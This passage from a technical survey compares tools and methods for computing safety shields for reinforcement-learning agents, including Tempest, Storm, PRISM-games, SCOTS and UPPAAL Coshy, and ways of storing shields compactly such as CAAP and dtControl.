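Writing the model is usually the hardest part of this process. Pranger and Könighofer therefore also provide MiniGridSafe, an extension of the grid-world library MiniGrid that generates the PRISM file automatically. The generated variables match the environment's, so the user doesn't need to write a translation function.

MiniGridSafe adds tiles where the agent may slip, actions that may repeat by accident, and other agents that follow lists of tasks, such as going to a cell or following the learner. If there are adversaries, the generated model is a stochastic game, which combines chance with opposing players. The shield then protects against the worst the adversary could do, which may be stricter than necessary if the adversary only patrols a fixed route.

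In the first experiment, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. It gains 1 point at the goal and loses 1 in the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and others without a shield, and averaged five runs for each setting. Both groups of shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

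The shielded agent's few violations are expected, because the threshold applies to each action and the agent takes many actions. In the second experiment, the threshold was 0 and an adversary tried to catch the agent. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded ones never learned an effective way to escape.

The experiments show that the whole process works, but they provide little evidence about scaling. Pranger and Könighofer report neither the number of states nor the time needed to compute the shields.

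### Why value iteration can stop too early

With a horizon of h steps, value iteration needs h passes, and the result is exact apart from rounding. With an unlimited horizon, as in the MiniGridSafe experiments, the tool needs another stopping rule. Most tools stop when the values barely change between passes, but *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* warns that this does not guarantee the requested precision.

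Suppose a robot is stuck in a doorway. In each step, a vehicle hits it with probability 5 × 10^−7, it gets free with the same probability, and otherwise it stays stuck. The first two outcomes are equally likely, so its risk of eventually being hit is 0.5. In plain value iteration, the estimate of this risk starts at 0 and rises very slowly. If the algorithm stops when the relative change falls below 10^−6, Storm's default precision, it returns 0.25 after about 693,000 passes.

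This error is dangerous for a shield because the computed risk rises towards the true value, so stopping early makes actions appear safer than they are. With a threshold of 0.3, the shield would allow an action that leads to the doorway.

Interval iteration solves this by also computing an upper bound, which starts at 1 and falls. It stops only when the two bounds are close enough. In the doorway example, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.75 when the plain method would have stopped, and reducing the difference to 0.001 takes about 6.9 million passes. A shield that compares the upper bound with its threshold is safe even if the computation ends early, though it may block harmless actions. Storm also offers sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration, two newer methods with the same kind of guarantee.

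Games need an extra step to make the upper bound converge. Suppose a pursuer can wait indefinitely or attack, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.3. Each iteration sets the waiting state's upper bound to the larger of 0.3 and the previous bound, so it stays at 1 forever. An algorithm can correct this by detecting that waiting forever never harms the agent and lowering the bound to 0.3, the value of the pursuer's best action for leaving the state.

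Tempest had no sound algorithm for games until Pranger and Könighofer added one based on work by Eisentraut and colleagues. The Python library now uses sound methods automatically for both MDPs and games. A threshold of 0 is less affected by this problem, because a tool can find the states with risk 0 by analysing the graph, without numerical iteration.

### Storm's engines and diagrams with numbers

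Storm's main engines differ in how they store a model. The sparse engine explores the model state by state and stores it as a sparse matrix. The dd engine uses multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs), which are like BDDs except that their leaves can hold any number. The hybrid engine builds the model as an MTBDD, analyses the graph in that form and then converts the parts it needs for numerical work into a sparse matrix.

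An MTBDD for the car model tests 11 bits: five for the current state, one for the action and five for the next state. Each path ends in a leaf that gives the probability of that transition. The diagram needs only four leaves (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1) because the lead vehicle behaves the same way in every state. If the probability of e = 0 were different for every gap and speed, the diagram would have dozens of leaves and far fewer identical parts to merge.

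The values computed during the analysis can be harder to represent compactly than the model. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) gives a seven-state example in which a computer joining a network picks an address and checks whether it is already in use. After five passes of value iteration, all seven states have different values, so the MTBDD saves nothing. An MTBDD needs at least one leaf for each distinct value, and value iteration typically goes through many intermediate values before it converges. Klein et al. also note that the diagram for the values can be large even when the model's diagram is compact.

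A finished shield contains only a yes or no for each action, so it may compress well, but the solver has to store all the intermediate numbers while computing it. With a threshold of 0, the solver does not need these numbers, because graph analysis needs only sets of states. This fits the advice in *Engines*, a guide on Storm's website, which recommends the dd engine for large, structured models when the query needs little numerical work. It recommends the sparse engine for moderately sized or irregular models and for long numerical computations.

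PRISM's default engine, called "hybrid", instead keeps the model as an MTBDD throughout and stores only the values in an array. *A STORM is Coming* (Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, 2017) explains that Storm's hybrid engine corresponds to PRISM's sparse engine. Users who compare published results therefore need to check which tool's hybrid engine is meant.

According to PRISM's website, the tool's hybrid engine can normally handle 10^7 to 10^8 states on a typical PC. The MTBDD engine has handled 10^10 or 10^11 states in some case studies. However, according to the manual page *Computation engines*, the MTBDD engine's performance is hard to predict and often poor when the model or the solution contains many distinct probabilities.

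### How the engines compare

*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* compares the engines on 96 benchmark problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory. The "sound" column shows the sparse engine with sound stopping rules, and the "exact" column shows it with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. In the "automatic" column, Storm selects a configuration based on simple features of the model.

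| | Sparse | Hybrid | dd | Sound | Exact | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 73 | 67 | 40 | 73 | 43 | 84 |
| Not supported | 0 | 11 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Out of time or memory | 19 | 16 | 12 | 21 | 39 | 10 |
| Incorrect result | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The dd engine's total is low mostly because it does not support some of the problems. Of the problems each engine supports, dd solved 74%, sparse 76% and hybrid 79%. Only dd or hybrid, the two engines that use decision diagrams, could solve some problems. Dehnert and colleagues had also found no clear winner in 2017. The hybrid engine was usually faster than dd, but dd solved several large problems on which hybrid ran out of resources.

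Sound stopping rules added little overhead in this comparison, although they were somewhat favoured because they needed a precision of only 10^−3, compared with 10^−6 for the standard methods. They still produced some incorrect results, and only exact arithmetic produced none.

*Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) adds MTBDDs to PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for games with chance, and compares them with the tool's explicit engine, using up to 16 GB of memory. Each pair in the table gives the number for MTBDDs first and the number for explicit storage second, and times are in seconds.

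| Game | States | Building | Graph analysis | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on a 20 × 20 grid | 1.4 million | 1.0 / 18.8 | 77.7 / 1,544 | 82.8 / 14.5 |
| Investors | 4.1 million | 0.1 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 83.8 | 16.0 / 169.8 |
| Human-robot navigation | 8.7 million | 2.7 / 10,010 | 48.8 / 313.8 | 12.0 / 7.6 |
| Task scheduling | 9.6 million | 4.6 / 169.2 | 7.8 / 660.2 | 6,624 / 1,268 |
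| Human-robot navigation, larger | 17.1 million | 4.8 / out of memory | 138.7 / – | 27.1 / – |

MTBDDs were faster at building the games and analysing their graphs in every case, though Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the explicit code for building models was not highly optimized. Value iteration was often slower with MTBDDs, as the problem of distinct values would suggest. In the scheduling game, the slowdown outweighed the time saved on building the game and analysing its graph. The strategies were always smaller when stored as MTBDDs. For the investors game in the table, the strategy took 0.3 MB instead of 15.5 MB.

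### How large Tempest's games have been

In *TEMPEST*, Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) tested the original tool on a warehouse robot that must avoid colliding with other robots. They varied the warehouse from 2 × 3 to 20 × 3 shelves, which gave games with 5,184 to 186,624 states. The horizon was 14 steps. Pre-shields and post-shields took the same time to compute.

The shields used a relative threshold of 0.9. Tempest's 2021 version rates each action by its probability of staying safe and blocks it if this is less than 0.9 times that of the best available action. If the best action is completely safe, the shield therefore allows actions with a risk of up to 0.1, whereas the rule Jansen and colleagues used for PAC-MAN would allow no risk. An absolute threshold of 0.9 in the 2021 notation corresponds to 0.1 in tempestpy, which uses risks instead of safety probabilities.

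The same version can also compute "optimal shields", which weigh the agent's performance against a penalty for interfering. One such shield overrides a traffic light's controller when too many cars are waiting. Tempest computed it orders of magnitude faster than an earlier program by Avni and colleagues.

Even the largest warehouse game is small. Storing one 8-byte value per state takes only 1.5 MB, so these tests do not show where Tempest reaches its limit. A rough estimate is possible for agents that move in turn on a 10 × 10 grid, each with five moves, if the matrix uses 16 bytes per transition:

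| Agents | States | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.6 MB |
| 3 | 3 million | 240 MB |
| 4 | 400 million | 32 GB |
| 5 | 50 billion | 4 TB |

A laptop could store the game with two opponents, and a workstation with 64 GB of memory could store it with at most three. The Python library makes shields easier to use but does not change how memory use grows as opponents are added. To use Tempest on a larger model, an engineer still has to shrink the model, split it or limit the analysis to nearby states.

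Storm already contains some of what a symbolic version of Tempest would need. It can build MDPs as MTBDDs, and it has MTBDD solvers for stochastic games, which it uses internally for abstraction. Storm does not accept such games as input, so Tempest would have to connect these parts to its own game models and shield computation. Results from PRISM-games suggest that a symbolic version would help most with building the model and computing shields with a threshold of 0, while probabilistic shields may gain less.

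### PRISM-games and COOL-MC

PRISM-games covers more kinds of games than Tempest. It supports turn-based games, games in which players move simultaneously, and games with clocks, as described in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022). Games with simultaneous moves run on its explicit engine. Pranger and colleagues used PRISM-games to compute safe controllers comparable to their warehouse shields, but Tempest was faster.

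PRISM-games can export strategies, but Pranger and Könighofer write that it cannot natively export the non-deterministic strategies shields require, which can list several actions for each state.

The symbolic version by Kwiatkowska and colleagues nearly provides such a list. After value iteration, it computes the value of each action and keeps every action that matches the best value in that state. If the property is the lowest risk, this gives the same actions as a pre-shield with a threshold of 0. It leaves out actions that carry a small but acceptable risk, such as accelerating at (d=3, v=1) in the car game, where braking has risk 0.

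Comparing each action's value with a fixed threshold instead would produce a probabilistic pre-shield in symbolic form. Kwiatkowska and colleagues did not compute shields, although this looks like a small change to their algorithm. They also used the simple stopping rule, so a shield based on their code would need a sound stopping rule.

COOL-MC, a tool by Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez, instead uses Storm to check an agent after training. Once the agent's policy is fixed, only random transitions remain in the model, so the model checker can compute the probability that this agent breaks the rule. The analysis needs only the states that the policy can reach. In the car model, for example, a policy that always brakes never leaves the initial state.

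Such a check finds a dangerous policy but doesn't correct it or protect the agent during training. It can still complement a shield by computing the shielded agent's total risk over a run.

| Tool | Model class | Engine | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Markov chains and MDPs, including versions with continuous time or hidden states | Sparse matrices, MTBDDs or both | Probabilities, expected costs and strategies | Chosen precision with sound methods, apart from rounding; exact results with fractions |
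| Tempest and tempestpy | MDPs and turn-based stochastic games | Explicit-state only for shields | Risk of each action; pre-shields and post-shields | Each action's risk stays within the threshold if any available action meets it |
| PRISM-games | Turn-based, simultaneous-move and timed stochastic games | Explicit; MTBDDs for turn-based games | Optimal values and strategies | No fixed error bound with the simple stopping rule of the 2022 symbolic version |
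| COOL-MC | MDPs with a trained policy | Storm | Probability that the policy breaks the rule | Applies only to the policy checked; no enforcement at runtime |

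## Tools for continuous and hybrid dynamics: SCOTS and UPPAAL

Tempest and PRISM-games need a model with finitely many states, but positions, speeds and voltages vary continuously. To apply a game solver, an engineer divides each variable's range into intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes called cells. Each cell becomes one state of the game. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10^4 cells, three give 10^6 and six give 10^12.

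Wider cells require less computation because there are fewer of them. Doubling their width in every dimension divides the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. But the shield treats all points in a cell alike, so it allows an action only if the action is safe from all of them. A grid that is too coarse may therefore leave no winning region, even when the real system is easy to keep safe.

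*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no choice of action. A point moves clockwise around the origin of a plane by 1.2 radians per step and must not hit a round obstacle centred there. Its distance from the origin never changes, so every starting point outside the obstacle is safe.

Suppose x and y range from −2 to 2, the cells are 1 unit wide and the obstacle's radius is less than 1. The obstacle touches the four central cells, so the solver marks them as unsafe. From (1, 0) the point moves to (0.36, −0.93), which lies in a central cell, so the solver also marks the cell containing (1, 0) as unsafe. The first pass removes all eight cells along the sides for the same reason, and the second removes the four corner cells, leaving no safe cells.

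### How SCOTS builds the game

SCOTS, which Rungger and Zamani (2016) present in *SCOTS*, is an open-source C++ program that computes controllers for systems described by differential equations. The user supplies the equations, the grid and the time τ between decisions. For each cell and action, the program simulates the system from the centre of the cell for one time step. It then uses a growth bound to work out how far from this result any other point in the cell could end up:

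β(r, u) = e^(L(u)τ) · r + ∫₀^τ e^(L(u)s) · w ds.

Here r is half the width of the cell in each dimension, w bounds the disturbances, and L(u) is a matrix that bounds how strongly the variables affect one another's rates of change under action u. Every possible successor lies in a box around the simulated point that extends β in each direction. SCOTS adds a transition from the starting cell to every cell the box touches. If the box extends beyond the grid, SCOTS removes the action from the starting cell.

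For a single variable with L = 1 per second, τ = 0.3 seconds and no disturbances, the box is e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 cells wide and touches two or three cells. If six variables all behaved this way, the box would touch between 64 and 729 cells. The number of transitions therefore grows faster than the number of cells.

The box usually includes points that the system cannot reach, which give the environment extra moves. The shield may therefore block harmless actions, but the approximation never makes a dangerous action look safe. The program then solves the safety game with the agent moving first. For a safety rule, the result is a pre-shield, and looking up an action requires only the current cell. Outside the winning region, SCOTS's controller allows every action, so a shield needs its own fallback there.

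The guarantee applies only at the moments of decision, so a vehicle could clip the corner of an obstacle between decisions unless the engineer enlarges the obstacle in the model. Rungger (2017) also warns in *SCOTS (0.2)*, the manual for the second version, that the program does not use validated numerics, so rounding errors and inaccuracies in the simulation could in principle invalidate the result.

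### Running times and the cost of BDDs

The 2016 version of SCOTS stores the transitions, the winning region and the controller as BDDs. Rungger and Zamani used two problems to compare it with the earlier tools Pessoa and CoSyMA and with an unpublished program from the University of the Federal Armed Forces (UniBW) in Munich. In the first problem, a vehicle with three state variables must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The second is a pure safety problem in which a DC-DC converter with two state variables must keep its current and voltage within bounds.

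| Problem | Tool | Transitions | Building the model (s) | Solving the game (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Pessoa | 34.0 million | 13,509 | 535 |
| Vehicle | SCOTS | 37.3 million | 100 | 413 |
| Vehicle | SCOTS, obstacles removed first | 19.0 million | 53 | 210 |
| Vehicle | UniBW | 28.4 million | 2.33 | 0.22 |
| Converter | Pessoa (faster setting) | not given | 479 | 65 |
| Converter | SCOTS | not given | 18 | 75 |
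| Converter | CoSyMA | not given | not given | 8.3 |

The grid in the vehicle example has 51 × 51 × 35 = 91,035 cells, and each cell has about 410 transitions. A bit vector for the winning region would take up 11 kB. Almost all the work is in handling the transitions.

The UniBW program built the model more than 40 times as fast as SCOTS, on a processor with a lower clock speed. Rungger and Zamani attribute most of this difference to the overhead of managing BDDs. The UniBW program also solves the game with a different algorithm, similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which explains much of its lead in the last column. CoSyMA stores its model in hash tables but also builds a different kind of abstraction, so its time doesn't depend on the data structure alone.

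SCOTS version 0.2 runs without a BDD library for ordinary safety and reachability problems. For safety rules, it uses the linear-time backward traversal of an explicit-state solver. Users still need BDDs to write their own synthesis algorithms. The 2016 paper gives no memory figures, but according to Rungger, an aircraft landing example in the new version requires 32 GB.

Independent tests suggest that SCOTS works best with few variables. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) reports that SCOTS performed very well on two-dimensional problems but, with a three-hour limit, failed on five problems, four of which had at least four variables. *SENSE* (2018), which presents a tool for controllers that communicate over a network, notes that SCOTS builds its model one cell at a time and so scales worse with dimension than SENSE does.

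SCOTS's project page at the Technical University of Munich describes the program as a baseline implementation, and later tools have tried to speed up the same approach. Each pair of cell and action needs its own independent simulation, so many processors can share the work. The pFaces framework, by Mahmoud Khaled and Majid Zamani, does this on multi-core processors and graphics cards. But with 100 intervals per variable, even a thousandfold speed-up allows only one and a half more dimensions in the same time. Memory also remains a limit, since a six-dimensional winning region at this resolution takes up 125 GB at one bit per cell.

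### Three UPPAAL tools

UPPAAL is a family of tools for systems whose behavior depends on time. UPPAAL Tiga solves timed games without a grid because it handles whole ranges of clock values at once. UPPAAL Stratego uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy with low expected cost, and it can restrict the learner to actions that a previously computed safe strategy allows.

UPPAAL Coshy (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) computes such safe strategies for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The main example is a ball that loses a random part of its speed at each bounce. A player must keep the ball from ever coming to rest, and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. A hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up.

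The user writes the model in UPPAAL's graphical language and asks for a shield with a query:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
  { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
```

The first line requires that the ball never enter the location "Stop". The second defines the grid, with 1,300 intervals for the velocity v, 550 for the height p and two possible locations, for a total of 1,430,000 cells. Coshy sets any variable missing from this list to its initial value, so leaving out one that affects safety can make the shield unsafe.

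To find the transitions, Coshy places n evenly spaced samples along each dimension of a cell, for a total of n^k samples in k dimensions. It applies each action to each sample and simulates the model until the next decision. The cell where the simulation ends becomes a possible successor. If the outcome is random, the user can set Coshy to repeat each simulation m times. Because a simulation can run for any length of time, decisions don't have to come at fixed intervals.

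Coshy then solves the safety game on these transitions. Stratego can use the result as a pre-shield while it learns, and UPPAAL's statistical tests can estimate how often the shielded agent fails.

The user must also decide how Coshy treats states outside the grid. By default, it reports an error if a simulation leaves the grid. Counting all outside states as unsafe makes the shield stricter. In the ball example, the shield then prevents hits that would make the ball faster than 13 m/s. If outside states count as safe, the shield allows more actions but offers no protection there.

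In the complete example, Stratego first trained without a shield, with the goal of hitting the ball as rarely as possible. It learned never to hit the ball, and the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the learned strategy hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds, and none of 10,000 runs failed.

| Model | Cells | Samples per dimension | Simulations per sample | Synthesis time |
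|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 3 | 1 | 218 s |
| DC-DC converter | 136,800 | 3 | 20 | 1,430 s |
| Random walk against a deadline | 40,000 | 4 | 20 | 82 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |

The converter has about a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long, largely because Coshy simulated each sample 20 times. Systems with more dimensions would take much longer. With three samples per dimension, a six-dimensional grid of 10^12 cells requires 7.3 × 10^14 simulations per action, which would take about 23 years at a million simulations per second.

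### What simulation does to the guarantee

Coshy's shields have no proof of safety, because simulation can miss transitions and the solver then does not account for everything the environment can do. SCOTS errs in the opposite direction by adding transitions that may not exist.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose every cell has width 1, and a step stretches one cell to 1.35 times its width, so that it covers the range from 0.9 to 2.25. This range overlaps the cells [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3). With n = 2, Coshy simulates only the two ends and misses the middle cell. If that cell is unsafe, the shield may allow an action it should block. With a third sample in the centre, which lands at 1.575, Coshy detects the middle cell too.

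Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* and compared it with JuliaReach, a tool that computes boxes guaranteed to contain every successor. On a grid of 3.6 million cells for the bouncing ball, sampling with n = 4 took 19 minutes, while JuliaReach took 41 hours, or about 0.02 seconds per cell-action pair. JuliaReach also needed the fine grid and very short time steps. With steps twice as long, it ran for more than 24 hours and classified the initial state as unsafe. The two shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly stricter.

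To test the sampled shields, the researchers let an agent choose actions at random for a million episodes while the shield corrected it. They used a random agent because a trained one might rarely attempt anything dangerous. With 900,000 cells, an unsafe run occurred at n = 2 but none occurred at n = 4, and synthesis took only 24 seconds longer at n = 4.

If N independent episodes contain no failure, the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the failure probability is about 5.3/N. A million episodes without failure therefore support a safety probability of at least 99.9995%, the figure Brorholt and colleagues give for most of their models. For the ball they give 99.9999%, which would take about five million episodes.

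The 2025 tests of Coshy are weaker, with 10,000 runs per shield. They support a failure probability of at most 0.00053 per run. (The paper's summary gives the safety probability as 99.47%, apparently a typo for 99.947%.) For the ball, whose runs last 120 seconds, this bound still allows about 140 failures in a year of continuous play. The tests also provide little evidence about states that the runs seldom visit.

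In the 2023 experiments on a DC-DC converter with about 310,000 cells, n = 2 produced a shield that passed the million-episode test, but with n = 3 or 4 the solver found the initial state losing. The n = 2 shield existed only because sampling had missed some transitions. Missing them may have been harmless, since a path from cell to cell can combine steps that no single real run could take. Still, finding a winning region with few samples is not evidence that the region is correct.

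Finer grids gave shields that passed the test at every setting. With n = 4, the computation took 36 minutes for one car following another (1.5 million cells), 79 minutes for the converter (7.0 million) and more than five hours for an industrial oil pump (1.1 million). The pump took longest because it has the most dimensions.

In the car-following task, an agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. The second agent did worse because it had learned a strategy that the shield often overrode.

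### Changing the coordinates

A rectangular grid does not work for the circling point because the point's path cuts across the cells. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) solve this by using the point's angle and distance from the origin as coordinates. The distance never changes, so the point stays in the same row of cells and never enters a row that touches the obstacle. These coordinates remove the need for a finer grid on the four-unit-wide square.

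In general, a function f converts the original coordinates into new ones. To find the successors of a new state t under action a, the tool converts t back, applies the original dynamics δ and converts the result again:

δ_new(t, a) = f(δ(f⁻¹(t), a)).

At runtime, the shield applies f to the current state and looks up the cell that contains the result. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a safe shield in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones. The proof assumes that the transitions are correct, so a shield based on sampling still has the weakness described above.

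In the bouncing-ball example, the mechanical energy per unit of mass, E = 9.81p + v²/2, replaces the height p as a coordinate. This energy stays constant while the ball is in the air. A ball released from rest at five metres has an energy of 49.05. After 0.1 seconds its height is 4.95 metres and its velocity v is −0.98 m/s, but its energy is unchanged. The second coordinate is velocity, which together with energy determines the height. When the solver used energy and height instead, it marked every cell as unsafe, because that pair doesn't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

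| Model | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Time, original | Time, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The paper's abstract claims an improvement of several orders of magnitude in three case studies, but only the ball supports this. Even there, the time saving is probably overstated, because the 19 minutes match the 2023 result for a grid of 3.6 million cells, not 520,000. A comparison within Coshy is more informative. Changing from the original coordinates to the new ones reduced the number of cells from 1,430,000 to 1,300 (a factor of 1,100) and the time from 218 seconds to 5 (a factor of about 44).

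The researchers chose the grids so that the resulting shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair allows everything the other does. The transformed shields did not hurt learning, and in all three models the best result came from an agent that used one.

The pole on the cart has no known useful conserved quantity, so the researchers derived the new coordinates from a failed attempt. The rule concerns only the pole, so they left out the cart's position and speed. On a 20 × 20 grid for the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, no cell was winning. They therefore stopped the computation early, after three passes, when the remaining cells still showed the rough shape of the safe region, a curved band. They fitted a cubic polynomial q(θ) to the middle of the band and replaced ω with ω − q(θ), which straightens the band. In the new coordinates, 20 × 20 cells were enough for a complete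 shield.

### When the grid is still too large

A change of coordinates is worth trying first if the system has a conserved quantity or the safe region has a recognizable shape. It takes little effort, and a wrong choice of coordinates can usually be recognized by an empty winning region.

Another option is to use several resolutions, because most cells lie far from the border between safe and unsafe states and can be larger. Mascot, which builds on SCOTS, combines coarse and fine grids and computes transitions only where it needs them. MPI-SWS's *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis* reports that Mascot was five times faster than SCOTS on a standard benchmark. That speedup is useful but doesn't offset adding even one dimension with 100 intervals, which multiplies the number of cells in a uniform grid by 100. *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings*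 (2018) presents ARCS, a prototype that refines a non-uniform partition step by step and stores the resulting model in BDDs.

Splitting the system reduces the number of cells far more if its parts interact weakly. Two games with three variables each have 2 × 10^6 cells in total, compared with 10^12 for the joint game. Each game must treat the other part's influence as a disturbance, which in SCOTS means a larger w and wider boxes. If the influence is strong, both games may lack a winning region. The local shields for the car platoon avoided this by relying on rules that the other cars' shields enforced.

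The engineer can also stop after h passes, which gives a shield that guarantees safety for only h steps. For the pole on the cart, three steps last 0.06 seconds. Stopping early saves no memory on a full grid, unlike computing the shield at runtime for nearby states. But the errors of a coarse grid accumulate with every pass, so a grid that leaves no winning region in the long run may still give a usable shield for a few steps.

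Some methods do not use a grid. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill et al., 2019) approximates a trained neural network with a simple program, then searches for a polynomial that separates the states this program can reach from the unsafe ones. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program is a single formula, −12.05η − 5.87ω. At runtime, the program takes over whenever the network's action would move the system out of the region bounded by the polynomial.

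The difficulty then depends on the form of the program and the polynomial rather than on the number of cells. But the shield can be stricter than necessary, as with other backup policies, and a suitable polynomial may not exist. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* also relies on polynomials, and its method failed on two problems that SCOTS solved.

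## Storing the shield and looking up safe actions

Solving the game gives the safe actions for every state, and the full list can be too large for the machine that has to use it. A plain table needs one bit per state and action. With eight actions, each state takes one byte, so 10^8 states need 100 MB and 10^10 states need 10 GB. The four agents on the 10 × 10 grid have 10^8 joint positions, so their table fits into a phone's memory. But embedded devices often have only a few kilobytes (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, *dtControl 2.0*, 2021), and 4 kB holds a table for only 4,096 states.

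The size also depends on what the table contains. Storing each action's risk as an 8-byte number, which lets the user change the threshold later, would take 6.4 GB for the same 10^8 states. Storing only the winning region would take 12.5 MB, but the shield would then have to compute every action's successors at runtime.

File formats can waste a lot of space. In a cruise-control example by Ashok and colleagues, the UPPAAL Stratego strategy for about 300,000 states takes 418 MB, or about 1,400 bytes per state. Storing the same information at one byte per state would take about 0.3 MB, plus an index if the states do not fill a regular grid.

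### Tables, diagrams, trees and circuits

A table is the fastest way to store the shield for lookup in software. In the car game, the program computes the position 8v + d and reads the two bits stored there. But the table also has entries for states that no run can reach. A hash table omits these states but must store each remaining state's description next to its actions. If the description takes 8 bytes and the actions take one, a hash table saves memory only when fewer than one in nine potential states needs an entry.

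To check whether an action is safe, the program starts at the root of a BDD over state and action bits and follows at most one branch per bit. For 10^8 states and eight actions, there are 27 state bits and 3 action bits, so checking one action takes at most 30 steps and checking all eight takes at most 240. A diagram that stores sets of safe actions at its leaves returns all the safe actions for a state in at most 27 steps.

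The inner nodes of a decision tree compare variables with numbers, as in "d < 4", and each leaf lists the allowed actions. One comparison can replace several bit tests, and different branches can test the variables in different orders. But a tree cannot share identical subtrees, so it may repeat the same one many times.

A logic circuit computes all the answers in parallel, which suits shields built into hardware. In the car game, the output for "accelerate" is

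(d₂ ∧ d₁ ∧ d₀) ∨ (¬v₁ ∧ d₂) ∨ (¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₀ ∧ d₁),

which takes seven two-input gates and two inverters. Larger circuits vary enormously with the method that produces them, as the hard-drive controller with either 66 or 3.7 million gates showed.

| Form | Size in the car game | Lookup time | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 8 bytes | One memory access | Yes |
| BDD | 12 nodes | At most one step per bit | Yes |
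| Decision tree | 8 tests | One comparison per level | If all states in a leaf allow the same actions |
| Circuit | 7 gates and 2 inverters for "accelerate" | Signal delay through the gates | If built from the full relation |

### How CAAP merges cells

UPPAAL Coshy, which computes shields by simulating samples from a grid, initially stores the allowed actions of every cell. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so Brorholt and colleagues developed an algorithm called CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings) to merge them into larger boxes, or regions. At the start, each cell is its own region. The algorithm then works as follows:

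1. Choose an unprocessed region, giving priority to low values of the variables.
2. Pick a variable at random and extend the region upwards to the next cell boundary.
3. Keep the extension if all cells in the larger region allow the same actions, if it overlaps no finished region, and if it leaves no original region with a remainder that isn't a rectangle.
4. Otherwise, undo the extension and stop extending the region in that variable. If only the condition about remainders fails, first try extending the region to the far edge of the regions it has cut.
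5. When the region cannot grow in any variable, mark it as finished and return to step 1, until the finished regions cover the whole grid.

The condition about remainders always holds on a fresh grid, because an extension always adds whole cells. It matters when the input is a tree that already has larger regions.

In the car game, CAAP starts at speed 0 and gap 0, where no action is allowed. It can extend this region through all four speeds but not to a gap of 1, where a stationary car may brake. Continuing in the same way, it merges the 32 cells into nine regions. This program represents them as a tree:

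```
if (d < 1) return NONE;
if (d < 2) return v < 2 ? BRAKE : NONE;
if (v < 1) return BOTH;
if (d < 4) return v < 3 ? BRAKE : NONE;
if (v < 2) return BOTH;
return d < 7 ? BRAKE : BOTH;
```

The tree gives the same answer as the table in all 32 states, including any wrong answers, so merging cannot fix a Coshy shield whose simulations missed a transition.

| Model | Cells | Regions | Reduction factor | Time |
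|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| DC-DC converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

These factors overstate the memory saved. The ball's player has two actions, so a table needs two bits per cell, or 358 kB. A tree with 2,972 leaves has 2,971 tests, which need about 48 kB if each takes 16 bytes, so the saving is about sevenfold. For the water tank, the tree is larger than the table, at 368 bytes compared with 42. Half of the ball's cells describe a ball that has already stopped, and these are easy to merge because they are all unsafe.

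The tree may need more leaves than there are regions. For example, if four rectangles surround a fifth like the blades of a pinwheel, any first split cuts one of the rectangles in two. CAAP is also greedy and does not guarantee the fewest regions. For the ball, the change of coordinates described earlier does better even before merging, with a grid of 1,300 cells, though the resulting shield is not identical.

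CAAP is a separate program from UPPAAL, so the user saves the shield from UPPAAL as a JSON file, runs CAAP on it and loads the result back into UPPAAL, which can then simulate the compact shield or train an agent with it.

### Splitting the table with dtControl

The tool dtControl works in the opposite direction, starting with all states in one group and splitting them. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, describe the basic algorithm. If u stands for a set of allowed actions and p_u for the share of states in a group that have this set, the group's entropy is

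−Σ p_u log p_u.

A group's entropy is zero if all its states allow the same actions. The algorithm tries many possible tests for splitting a group in two, picks the one that minimizes the combined entropy of the resulting groups, and repeats this within each group until every entropy is zero.

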